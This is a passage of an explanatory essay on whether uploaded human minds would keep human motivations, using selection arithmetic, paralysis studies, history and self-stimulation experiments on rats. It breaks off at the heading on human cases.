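# Evolution among uploaded minds: human motivations, pleasure loops and survival

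## What an uploaded mind is and what would make uploads evolve

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a mind that runs as software, made by scanning a person's brain and modelling it closely enough for the model to behave as the brain did. Uploads are also called "emulations" or "ems", and Holden Karnofsky calls them "digital people" in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*. No human upload exists, but philosophers and economists have studied the idea, largely because computers can copy software. An upload could therefore have a million living descendants within a few years, and they would not all stay alike. If some kinds left more copies than others, the population would evolve.

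People disagree about what uploads would evolve into. Human desires for food, company, status, children, rest and much else evolved in surroundings that an upload would never inhabit. A population of uploads might keep these desires anyway, lapse into pleasure that each mind produces for itself, or change until nobody alive today would recognise it as human. Fast evolution might protect the population or ruin it.

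### From a brain to a running copy

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a mind could be uploaded. Technicians would freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Image-processing software would use the scans to build a three-dimensional map of the neurons, the synapses connecting them and the strength of each connection. A large enough computer could then run the whole brain by combining this map with a computational model of how each element works.

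*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before the freezing and another after the modelling. While the brain is alive, researchers record its activity, because a wiring map does not show how readily each cell fires. They later check the model against the same recordings. Once the model runs, it needs a simulated or robotic body that feeds it sensations and carries out its commands.

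Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. Both match the original's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for evolution because uploads would spend most of their existence in situations that their originals never met, and a model that only reproduces known behaviour gives no reason to expect that it would act as the person would there.

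Nobody is close to uploading a human. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete synapse-level wiring maps exist only for small animals, and the largest human sample is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers have fully checked 104 neurons. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain steering a virtual body, which many people took for the first upload of an animal. The Carboncopies Foundation replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming came from routines preprogrammed into the body, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) agreed in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that no one has uploaded a fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

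The fly model lacks most of what underlies motivation in a living fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning, hormonal changes and internal state are largely missing from the model, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A living fly responds differently to the same sugar when it is hungry, sated, aroused or about to lay eggs. The model also gives every neuron the same electrical properties, as Mineault explains, and scales all connection strengths by a single constant that its makers found by trial and error. Such a model can reproduce a feeding reflex without anything that could be called wanting to eat.

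A human upload would have to do much better and reproduce a particular person. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes checking whether a supposed upload has an individual's memories or synaptic strengths. If it has neither, it is a generic model of the species. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) assume that an upload begins as an exact replica of one personality, with that person's memories, traits and values, and is then shaped by its own experiences. Most writing on the evolution of uploads makes the same large assumption. The question of whether human motivations would last depends on it, because otherwise the upload would not have those motivations to begin with.

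### What software permits

The most important new ability is exact copying. A human child is born with a new mix of genes and takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom points out that a copied upload is identical to its original and therefore adult at once, so uploads could reproduce "virtually instantaneously". A rough calculation supports this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which a link carrying a terabyte per second could transfer in 20 to 45 minutes. A more detailed model would take longer, but the scarce resource would still be the second computer needed to run the copy.

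A copy that nobody runs is a backup. It needs only storage, protects the upload against accidents, and preserves the mind as it was on a certain date, so anyone can later compare the running upload with its earlier state.

Hardware also sets the pace of an upload's subjective time. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would experience nearly three years in a calendar day. An operator could also slow the upload down, or stop it for a decade without its noticing. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on running mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips, rather than raw processing power. This suggests that storing and running many copies may strain a computer centre sooner than running one copy fast.

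Anyone with access to an uploaded mind's file can change any of its parameters, but predicting what a change will do is very hard. The file holds trillions of connection strengths, none of them labelled "patience" or "love of one's children". An editor could work by trial and error, copying the mind, altering the copy, watching what happens, and keeping or deleting the result. The editor is then selecting among variants, which is already a small evolutionary process.

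Merging is the most speculative of these abilities. Bostrom imagines that neuroscience will one day isolate the modules of a mind, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to modules from other uploads, perhaps after some training to let them communicate. Merging two copies of the same person who have spent a year apart looks hard, because many of the same synapses will have changed in both, and averaging their strengths would not necessarily produce a mind that remembers both years.

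### Whether uploads meet the conditions for evolution

Biologists commonly give three conditions for evolution by selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals in the traits that vary (inheritance), and some variants must leave more copies than others (unequal copying). None of these conditions requires genes or cells, so software can meet them.

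A sceptic might doubt that uploads would vary enough to evolve. Biological evolution draws on random errors in copying DNA, and computers can almost eliminate copying errors. The machine computes a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, for both the original and the copy, and copies again if the two numbers differ. With enough checking, random mutation among uploads would nearly stop, and evolution would stop too if mutation were the only source of variation.

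Uploads would also vary for other reasons. Two identical copies begin to diverge as soon as they run, because they see and learn different things. Editors can deliberately make changes, including large ones. Recombining modules, as Bostrom describes, would produce combinations that no single brain ever had. The founders, the people who are originally scanned, would also differ from one another. Feygin and colleagues' paper is about how to choose the first founder, which they think matters because the upload will have the original's values. Using a standard psychological list of ten basic values, they would look for someone motivated more by benevolence and concern for all people than by power. Their advice makes sense only if people differ in lasting ways that a scan would carry over. Ten thousand founders would bring a wide range of human temperament, and selection could act on that range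 from the first day, without any new mutations. A population descended from one carefully chosen founder would start with far less variation and would have to get it from learning, editing and recombination.

Inheritance among uploads would be stronger than in biology, and it would differ in kind because copies could inherit what the original had learned. A child does not inherit her mother's knowledge of Spanish, but an upload's copy would keep any language the upload had learned, along with her grudges and recent changes of heart, provided the operator copied her current state. If the operator instead made every copy from an archived version, whatever each copy learned would be lost with it, and only differences between archived versions would be passed on. Whether experience affects evolution would therefore depend partly on a business decision about which version to copy.

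Unequal copying seems the hardest condition to avoid. Some uploads would want many copies of themselves and others none, and only some would earn enough to pay for the hardware or have owners who paid for it. People already differ in how much they reproduce. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average. He also notes that most people do not try to maximise their offspring. For example, few men donate as much sperm as sperm banks would take. Uploads might inherit this restraint from the people who were scanned, but it would protect a population only if nearly everybody had it, because a few lineages (a lineage is all the copies that descend from one scanned person or one edited version) that enjoyed multiplying would soon outnumber the rest.

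Limited hardware intensifies the competition. Unrestricted copying grows exponentially, with a possible doubling time of days or less according to Bostrom, and resources cannot keep up. Even a civilisation that spread in every direction at the speed of light would, by his estimate, add resources only in proportion to the square of elapsed time. A welfare system that guaranteed every new copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Average income would fall towards bare subsistence, a situation that the economist Robin Hanson has analysed in the most detail. Once the hardware is full, each additional copy from one lineage means one fewer from another. An authority could suspend this competition by rationing copies equally among lineages, but Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run.

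### Selection, drift and change within one mind

A population of uploads can change without selection. Suppose that half of a million uploads love music, and that a century later almost none do. Employers may have copied the unmusical slightly more often because they took fewer breaks. Selection would then have changed the mix of uploads without any individual losing a taste for music. Or a fire may have destroyed a computer centre that happened to house most of the music lovers, which would have changed the mix by chance rather than selection. Or every upload may have grown tired of music after four hundred subjective years. The same minds would still be there, so a count of copies by lineage would show nothing unusual.

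Drift is change in traits or values that selection has not favoured, so it includes the effects of both the fire and the boredom. The two still need separating because the boredom changed individual minds while the fire changed which minds existed, and a remedy for one kind of change may not work on the other. Rationing copies would have limited the influence of the employers' preferences but not the boredom, while restoring each upload from its backup every century would have removed the boredom but left the employers' influence unchanged.

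It would be easier to find out which kind of change had occurred in uploads than in people. An investigator could compare a mind with its own backup to see whether that individual had changed, and count copies to see whether some lineages had outgrown others. Restarting the whole population several times from one archive would also help, because fires would strike different lineages each time, whereas the employers' bias would push the population in the same direction in most runs. Boredom would do the same if it comes with great age, so a repeated result would not by itself prove selection.

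The processes can also combine. If an upload gets bored and an operator then copies its current state, the copies start out bored, and selection can act on a difference that began inside one mind.

Chance matters most when the population is small. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, selection outweighs chance when the population size multiplied by a variant's fractional advantage is much greater than one. For a 1% advantage among a million uploads, the product is 10,000, so selection should prevail. Among fifty uploads, it is only 0.5, too low for selection to outweigh chance. Accidents such as who volunteered and whose scan came out well might therefore matter a good deal in the first few years of uploading, and they would determine which variants selection later acted on.

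### How quickly a small advantage spreads

The speed of selection follows from simple arithmetic. Take a variant whose carriers leave, on average, 1 + s copies in each round of copying for every copy that the others leave. Let its odds be the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. Each round multiplies those odds by 1 + s, and so:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

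The variant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1. If it starts as one upload in a million and s is 1%, this takes about 1,390 rounds (ln(999,999) / ln(1.01)). The calendar time depends on the length of a round. For comparison, a human generation is roughly 25 years.

| Advantage per round (s) | Rounds to reach half | At 25 years a round | At a month a round | At a day a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
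| 0.1% | about 13,800 | about 346,000 years | about 1,150 years | about 38 years |
| 1% | about 1,390 | about 35,000 years | about 116 years | under 4 years |
| 10% | about 145 | about 3,600 years | about 12 years | about 5 months |

A 1% advantage would be very hard to notice in daily life. It would take longer than recorded history to bring a rare trait to half the human population, but less than a typical government's term to do the same among uploads that turned over daily. The starting frequency matters less than one might expect, since a variant that begins at one in a thousand still needs about 690 rounds, half as many as one that begins at one in a million.

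The growth is also easy to miss until late. If rounds are daily and s is 1%, an inspector who sampled the population once a year would find the variant in 0.14% of uploads after two years, 5% after three and 67% after four.

The daily column calls for some caution because a round means a turnover of the population, and fast copying does not guarantee fast turnover. While hardware is plentiful, a population that doubles every day completes a round every day, but it also needs twice as many computers each day, which cannot go on for long. Once the hardware is full, new copies can only replace old ones. If uploads typically ran for ten years before anyone deleted them, a round would take about ten years, however quickly files could be copied. Daily rounds on full hardware would mean that most copies last about a day. Whether uploads would accept such short lives, or anyone would impose them,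 depends on their motives and institutions.

The calculation assumes a constant advantage, but many advantages fade. A rare skill may earn a premium that disappears when half the population has it. The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes, but an owner or a government that noticed the variant at 5% of the population could stop the copying.

It also assumes that chance does not eliminate the variant early. In the standard model, where each individual leaves a random number of copies, a single carrier with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. With a hundred carriers, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 85%. Uploads would reach a hundred carriers more easily than animals do, since an owner who liked a variant could order a hundred copies at once.

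Inheritance has to be reliable too. Suppose that in each round 1% of the variant's copies lose the trait through learning or editing. The odds are then multiplied by about 1.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999, each round, so the variant never spreads. Changes within minds can cancel selection between them, or speed it up if they add the favored trait instead of removing it.

The formula works the same for any trait, whether diligence, cruelty or a fondness for copying oneself, but the value of s has to come from the details of particular cases. We would want to learn from those details whether human motivations last in minds that need neither food nor children, whether minds that can rewrite themselves collapse into pleasure or become unrecognisable, and which lineages survive when they compete at such speeds.

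## Whether a copied mind keeps its motivations in a new environment

People who expect uploads to stop behaving like humans usually argue that natural selection shaped human drives to suit particular bodies in particular surroundings. Hunger made people eat, fear kept them away from snakes and cliffs, and lust and tenderness led them to have children and keep them alive. An upload has no such body, and its surroundings are whatever its operators provide, so it seems to follow that it will behave differently.

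A copied mind would probably keep its human motivations in a new environment. Natural selection explains where those drives came from, but a drive can outlast the conditions that produced it. People still crave sugar, although it stopped being scarce long ago. An argument that uploads would lose human motivations, and not just act on them in odd ways, must also show that something in the new environment would weaken or replace them.

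### Response, learning and selection

A new environment can change an upload's behaviour in three ways, which work at very different speeds: the same dispositions can respond to new circumstances, the upload can learn, or selection can change which uploads are common. For example, an upload might never eat because nothing in its simulated body makes it hungry. Its dispositions haven't changed, and it skips meals for the same reason that a person skips lunch after a large breakfast. It could also have learned not to eat, by spending fifty subjective years among uploads who find meals childish and coming to agree with them. Learning here includes everything an upload absorbs from its culture. Under selection, operators might have made more copies of uploads that had never cared much about food, until few others were left.

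Only selection needs generations, or rounds of copying. A copied mind can begin responding to a new environment within an hour and learn within one lifetime, though an upload's lifetime might be very long.

An investigator could often tell the three apart by restoring the old conditions. Give the upload an empty stomach and the smell of bread. If it had merely been responding to its circumstances, it will want to eat at once. A learned contempt for meals may take years to wear off, or may never do so. If selection was responsible, this upload never had much appetite to recover, and anyone who wanted the appetite back would have to look for it in an archive of earlier minds. A population could therefore behave in ways that nobody today would recognise while every member kept its human motivations intact. (Deliberate editing of reward could change motivations faster than any of this.)

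### What the brain carries over and what the body supplies

A faithful copy would start with human drives because the circuits behind them are in the brain. Groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the brain's base, regulate hunger and thirst, and other circuits produce fear and attachment to particular people. A scan good enough to preserve someone's memories would capture these circuits too, and nobody knows how to leave them out while keeping the rest of the person. An uploaded woman would likely miss her husband and worry about being switched off on her first day as software.

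Whether she would get hungry is harder to predict, because the hunger circuits depend on signals from the rest of the body. These include blood sugar levels and nerve signals about how full the stomach is. They also include two hormones: ghrelin, which the stomach releases before meals, and leptin, which fat cells release in proportion to how much fat the body has stored. An upload's operators would have to supply substitutes for all of these. If they imitated the normal daily cycle, she would want virtual meals. If they fixed every signal at its level after a good meal, she would keep the capacity for hunger but never feel it.

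Leaving the signals out might be much worse than either. The brain treats low leptin as a sign of starvation, and the few children born unable to make the hormone are almost constantly hungry, however much they eat. An upload whose designers left out fat tissue might be ravenous for as long as it ran.

Other motives depend less on the body. Seeing or thinking of her husband is enough to make the woman miss him, so affection should survive even a crude simulated body. Curiosity and the wish for other people's respect seem similar. Fear and anger are harder to classify. The brain can recognise a threat by itself, but much of fear's feeling and force may come from a pounding heart and tight stomach. The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of such bodily changes. Walter Cannon objected in the 1920s that cats still behaved emotionally after losing the whole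 sympathetic nervous system, which drives the heart and sweat glands in emergencies. Nobody can test this with uploads yet, but the many people whose injuries have cut them off from much of their own bodies may offer evidence.

### Emotion after spinal cord injury

An injury to the spinal cord blocks messages in both directions between the brain and the parts of the body below the damage, so a higher injury cuts the brain off from more of the body. In *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 men who had been injured between 2 and 17 years earlier. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and compare how it felt with a similar experience from afterwards.

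| Feeling | Less than before | No change | More than before | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

The losses were greatest in men with injuries to the neck or upper back. One of them had dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could not reach it. He managed to put it out and knew he might have burned to death, but he did not feel afraid. He described his anger since the injury as "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another man still shouted and swore at injustice because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he said there was no heat in it.

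The men's accounts of sex bear most directly on motivation. Several with injuries high on the spinal cord had lost interest in casual partners, and one said that sex now mattered to him only with a woman he cared about. Men with injuries at the very bottom of the cord had kept most of their desire but usually could not have intercourse. One compared himself to a hungry man in front of a steak he cannot eat, and he kept going back to situations he knew would frustrate him. Uploads might end up in either condition, depending on which signals their simulated bodies sent and which acts those bodies allowed.

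Twenty-five years later, Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues repeated the study with 37 patients in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991) and got nearly the opposite result. They scored bodily sensations, such as shaking hands, separately from mental ones, such as a sense of having lost control. Among the 23 patients who could recall two well-matched frightening events, the average mental score rose from 10.8 before the injury to 13.1 after it, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. The mental score for anger also rose, but by too little to rule out chance. The patients also rated changes in five emotions on 20 scales, and the average change was towards stronger emotion on 18 of them. Patients with injuries higher on the spinal cord reported fewer bodily sensations of fear, but their mental fear was no weaker.

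Bermond and colleagues think that Hohmann's method produced his result. He asked for a notable event from before the injury but only a comparable one from after it, which would make the earlier feelings look stronger even if nothing had changed. He also conducted the interviews himself while believing the hypothesis. This is a serious criticism, but using able-bodied interviewers may also distort the answers. Hohmann was paraplegic, and some of his subjects admitted to him that they had given false answers to an earlier, able-bodied researcher. Bermond's interviewers were all able-bodied, though the team saw no sign that it mattered. Perhaps most telling, about a fifth of Bermond's patients changed their minds about their own emotions when they heard, at the end, that many theories give bodily feedback an important role, so their reports are weak evidence for either side.

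Later studies still disagree about whether spinal cord injury weakens emotion. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues, 2022) argues that emotion weakens after complete injuries high in the cord, where the damage disrupts control of the heart and blood pressure. It cites findings that people with such injuries have milder emotions and less anxiety than healthy people, and have trouble recognising basic bodily needs. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening or infuriating scenes. However, *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic* compared intensive-care patients on ventilators and found similar emotions in those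 with and without spinal injuries, which suggests that some of what injured people report comes from their situation.

All these results are compatible with a brain that still recognises threats and insults with little help from the body below the neck. Researchers disagree about how strongly the person then feels them. For an upload with a poor simulated body, the most likely loss is therefore in the intensity of its emotions. That could still matter a good deal, because someone who notices a fire calmly may not move as fast as someone who panics.

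### Wellbeing in locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme paralysis. Damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves a person fully conscious but able to move little except the eyes. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a 2011 survey by Bruno and colleagues in which 72% of 65 patients said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. They still wanted other things. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life. More than half (58%) would have refused resuscitation if their hearts stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

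In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed French patients for six years. Each patient rated life from −5, the worst period they had known, to +5, the best period before the illness. Of the 30 who gave a rating in both 2007 and 2013, 10 were stable, 11 had improved and 9 had got worse. New physical problems during the six years made no clear difference to the ratings. Patients who had to communicate through a yes-or-no code rated their lives lower than those who did not, so being able to talk to people evidently still mattered to them.

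The researchers had sent questionnaires to 197 patients, so those 30 are a small and possibly unusual part of the original group. Rousseau and colleagues also warn that patients' standards may have changed along with their circumstances, so a bedridden person's +3 may not mean what it would have meant before. Uploads' self-reports would have the same problem. An upload that says it is as happy as ever may have forgotten what it used to mean by "happy", although someone could wake the original backup and ask it.

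Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' wellbeing was mostly reasonable, though between 27% and 68% had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia. Caregivers and health workers tended to rate the patients' psychological state lower than the patients did. Even people who know these patients well misjudge what the condition is like, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions about how an upload would feel without a body.

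Neither kind of paralysis comes close to a full test. Spinal injury spares the face, the eyes and the blood supply, so hormones still reach the brain. Signals from the gut and heart also reach it through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord. Locked-in patients lose the ability to act but keep their senses. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, so their bodies were still sending signals. An upload might lose far more bodily input than any living patient or, with a good simulation, far less. The patients also grew up in ordinary bodies and have spent at most a few decades without full use of them. Their cases are evidence about how existing dispositions respond to a great loss and what people learn to live with, but not about selection, for which the nearest human evidence is historical.

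### How farming spread

Farming is the best-known case of a way of life that spread whether or not it made people better off. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that an acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of hunting ground. Farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi calls this kind of future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, an "evolutionary future".

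Assadi presents this history only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Even if it is right, competition changed how people lived but not necessarily what they wanted. A farmer could have the same hunger and the same love for his children as his foraging grandfather. Selection acted on societies and their practices, and many individuals switched from one way of life to another by learning.

Selection also had little time to remake human drives. Farming began roughly ten thousand years ago, or about 400 generations. That was long enough for a fairly common temperament to become dominant, but hardly long enough for a new one to spread. If a heritable trait gave its carriers a 1% advantage in each generation, its odds would have grown about 54-fold since then. A trait that began in a tenth of the population would have reached 86%, while one that began in one person in a million would still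 be in only about one in 19,000.

Uploads could go through 400 rounds of copying much sooner, and each copy would inherit the whole mind. Assadi therefore thinks competition among digital minds could change what they value as well as what they do. They might become more focused and committed to work, and enjoy it more or be more afraid of doing it badly. Goals that no longer served a purpose might disappear, as whales' feet did. Farming is only a partial precedent. It shows that competition can impose a life few would choose, but the claim that values could change rests on how easily minds could be copied and modified.

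Assadi also says that rapid technological change could slow this process, because whatever is advantageous today may become useless before it has had time to spread. He is writing about human institutions, but the point should apply to uploads too. If new hardware and new kinds of work arrived every few rounds, selection would keep changing direction. A long period of technical stagnation would be more dangerous to human motivations, because selection would keep favoring the same traits.

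### Why birth rates fell

People in rich countries have more food, medicine and money than any earlier society, yet they have fewer children. Bostrom points out that many couples have far fewer than they could afford, and that welfare programmes would support even the children they could not afford. He calls this an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Biologists would call it a mismatch, meaning that dispositions that once maximised fitness no longer do so because conditions have changed.

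Evolution gave most people a desire for sex and a fondness for babies, but not a strong desire for descendants as such. Those two drives used to be enough to keep people reproducing. Contraception now lets people have sex without having babies, and two children can satisfy a fondness for babies about as well as eight. The drives have stayed much the same, but their effect on fitness has changed.

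Culture can alter that effect within a generation or two. The Hutterites, whose women averaged nine children, see a large family as a sign of God's favour. Bostrom also cites findings that Roman Catholic women have about 20% more reproductive success than women of other religions, and that university-educated women have 35% less than women with under seven years of schooling. These differences are enormous by the standards of natural selection. If one woman in a million belonged to a sect like the Hutterites, all nine of her children grew up and stayed in it, and other women averaged two, the sect would make up half the population after about nine generations, or 230 years. If half the children left in each generation, it would take about seventeen generations. The Hutterites' share of the world's population is not growing at anything like this rate, perhaps because customs fade and children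 leave. Upload lineages could preserve their members' convictions more reliably, because copying a mind would copy its convictions too.

Mismatch between inherited motivations and a new environment helps human motivations last, at least for a while. People can spend their evenings on music instead of on extra children because selection has not caught up with contraception. Newly made uploads would be even more mismatched, because none of their inherited motivations would be aimed at copying files. Sex would not produce copies, and a copy would arrive as an adult with the upload's own memories, so it would be unlikely to evoke the feelings that a baby does.

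This protection would be temporary if nothing limited copying. Bostrom expects that if technology and society somehow stayed as they are now, humans would evolve either a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control, unless a culture that favoured large families became dominant first. The equivalent among uploads would be a desire to copy oneself, or a belief system that encouraged copying.

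### How constant human nature has been

The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan disagree about whether people have changed much in the past. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, Hanson warns readers to expect strange descendants, whose habits and attitudes will probably differ from theirs as much as theirs differ from their ancestors'. He thinks historical fiction hides how much people have changed by making people of the past too modern. Caplan replied in a review on Econlib that he sees "a largely constant human nature". He finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those of modern fiction, and Roman historians easier to make sense of than modern ones.

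In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this was a "tiny point" on which little else in the book depends, and that Caplan has read too much history to be typical of the readers Hanson was warning. Hanson also gives some evidence of change. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and domination than most foragers or farmers would have. He adds that past and present people still have enough in common for historians to understand one by analogy with the other, and he relies on the same kind of analogy to reason about uploads. Caplan's rejoinder, Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, does not return to the question.

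Hanson and Caplan disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson was writing about habits and attitudes and Caplan about human nature. A weaver who worked 70 hours a week in 1830 may have longed for leisure as much as anyone does now but been unable to afford it. Figures on working hours record what people did under pressure, and cannot by themselves show what they wanted. Elsewhere in the book, Hanson claims that growing wealth has moved people's values away from those of farmers and back towards those of foragers. If he is right, ten thousand years of farming suppressed the older attitudes without removing them, and they returned when conditions allowed. That would be evidence that human nature stayed constant even though behaviour changed a lot.

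Literature has different weaknesses as evidence. Readers preserved the plays that still moved them and lost many others, so the surviving works will seem familiar. A play can also show that jealousy existed in 1600 without showing how common or how strong it was. Still, Caplan's evidence counts against the idea that each new kind of society produces a new kind of person. Rome had slavery, no engines and a different religion, but its people's ambitions and resentments are still easy to understand.

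Shakespeare and the Roman histories are much weaker evidence about uploads. Everyone in them had a body, parents and the prospect of death, so they cannot show what happens to ambition or jealousy without those things. They also cover too few generations to reveal much about selection. About 80 generations have passed since Augustus, enough for a trait with a 1% advantage to rise from 10% of the population to 20%. Uploads replaced every month would go through 80 generations in less than seven years, and selection would continue after that. Caplan himself does not expect uploads to be typical humans, but his reason concerns which people would be copied.

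### Whether different needs would split uploads into different societies

In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Michael Ulrich expects the new environment to produce variety. He thinks uploads could do without air, water, food and normal gravity, but would need electricity, materials for making hardware, and temperatures and pressures that do not destroy their chips. He adds the means to communicate, partly because he expects uploads would need to work together to keep their minds in good order. These requirements are much easier to meet than a human body's, and uploads could meet them in places that would kill a person, including the vacuum of space.

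Ulrich argues that with so few constraints, humanity might divide into many kinds of society at once. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, over 500 million years ago, when most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record. Some uploads would live entirely in virtual worlds and care about the physical world only as far as it kept their computers running. Others would inhabit robot bodies and need roads, spare parts and places to go. Some might merge into a single enormous mind, and some people would refuse uploading altogether. These groups might quarrel over resources such as electricity, which the robots might want for building roads and the merged mind for more computing.

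Much of this could happen, but little of it follows from what uploads need. Having fewer constraints makes more ways of life possible, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt them. People in rich countries can afford to live in many more ways than they do, yet most settle in cities and take jobs. In Ulrich's main example, uploads need spare parts and roads because they have chosen to live in robots, presumably because they still like moving about in the physical world. The division therefore begins with a difference in motivation, which may have already existed among the people who were scanned.

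The basic needs might even make uploads more alike. Animals can share a forest because they eat different things, but every upload would need electricity and computing hardware. When competitors all depend on the same resources, the one that uses them most efficiently tends to displace the rest, unless they find separate places to live or agree to share. One side might then win Ulrich's quarrel over electricity for good, and many extinctions could follow the explosion of variety.

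Distance would do more than differences in physical needs to keep societies of uploads apart, especially if they ran fast. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an upload on Earth running at a thousand times human speed would wait at least 43 subjective minutes for a reply from there. A reply from Mars would take between about four subjective days and a month. Groups this far apart could hardly hold a conversation, and their language, manners and values might diverge even if they all ran on identical machines with identical needs.

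## Minds that can switch on their own pleasure

An upload with access to its own file could change its motivations without waiting for experience or selection. The brain circuits that make a person want food, company or praise also register when she gets them. A mind that could trigger those circuits directly might stop seeking food, company and praise. It would then be in a pleasure loop, producing its own reward and pursuing nothing else. Many writers call this wireheading, after experiments in which wires carried current into rats' brains. Those experiments and a few with human patients are the closest anyone has come to observing such a loop.

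### Rats with a lever

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident at McGill University in Montreal. As Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Olds had little practice at surgery, and an electrode he meant for a rat's midbrain ended up much too far forward. He switched the current on whenever the rat wandered into one corner of a tabletop, and the rat kept going back there. When he switched it on somewhere else, the rat began to prefer the new place.

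In an experiment published in 1954, Olds and Milner put rats in a box with a large lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. For three hours, each press sent current into the rat's brain, and for another half hour the lever did nothing. They divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus. According to SimpleStudy, these rats responded 75% to 92% of the time with the current on and 6% to 21% with it off. At many other sites the current made no difference, and at some the rats did all they could to avoid it.

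Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the work that followed. Without current, a rat pressed the lever about 25 times in its first hour, because the lever was in the way when it looked out of the box. After that it pressed at most five times an hour. Rewarding current raised the rate to at least 200 presses an hour, and to between 5,000 and 7,000 at the best sites in the brain. Each shock ended after half a second, so the rat had to let go and press again to get another. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

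To test whether the small box had merely given the rats a compulsive habit, Olds had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for current. Those running for current became as fast as those running for food. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 on the fourth, although they had received no current since the day before. In another test, the rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Well-fed rats running for current put up with far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food and were running for a meal.

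Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever for as long as they physically could, but those with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when the lever was available all day. One of the forebrain rats pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session but only 1,000 times in a full 24 hours.

In the longest test, Valenstein and Beer gave one rat constant access to brain stimulation for 20 days (*Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, 1964). The rat averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping. It must have taken breaks to drink, because a rat cannot live for 20 days without water.

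Other rats neglected food and water when they had to choose. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested 16 rats that got water only in a daily half-hour session. One lever delivered water, and another on the opposite wall delivered current. Over four days, eight of the rats almost entirely ignored the water. After two weeks of normal feeding and drinking, the researchers repeated the test with food, and the same eight ignored the food too.

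Rossi and Stutz also checked whether the current had taken away the rats' hunger and thirst. They had recorded when each rat shocked itself, and they gave it the same sequence of shocks again while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as usual, so they had still been hungry and thirsty during the earlier test but had preferred the current.

The eight rats that kept eating and drinking did so because their electrodes had missed the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that carries much of the brain's reward signalling. Seven of the other eight had electrodes in the bundle itself, and the last had one in a region where the bundle's fibres converge. An upload choosing where to stimulate itself would not depend on how accurately a surgeon placed an electrode.

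### The few human cases

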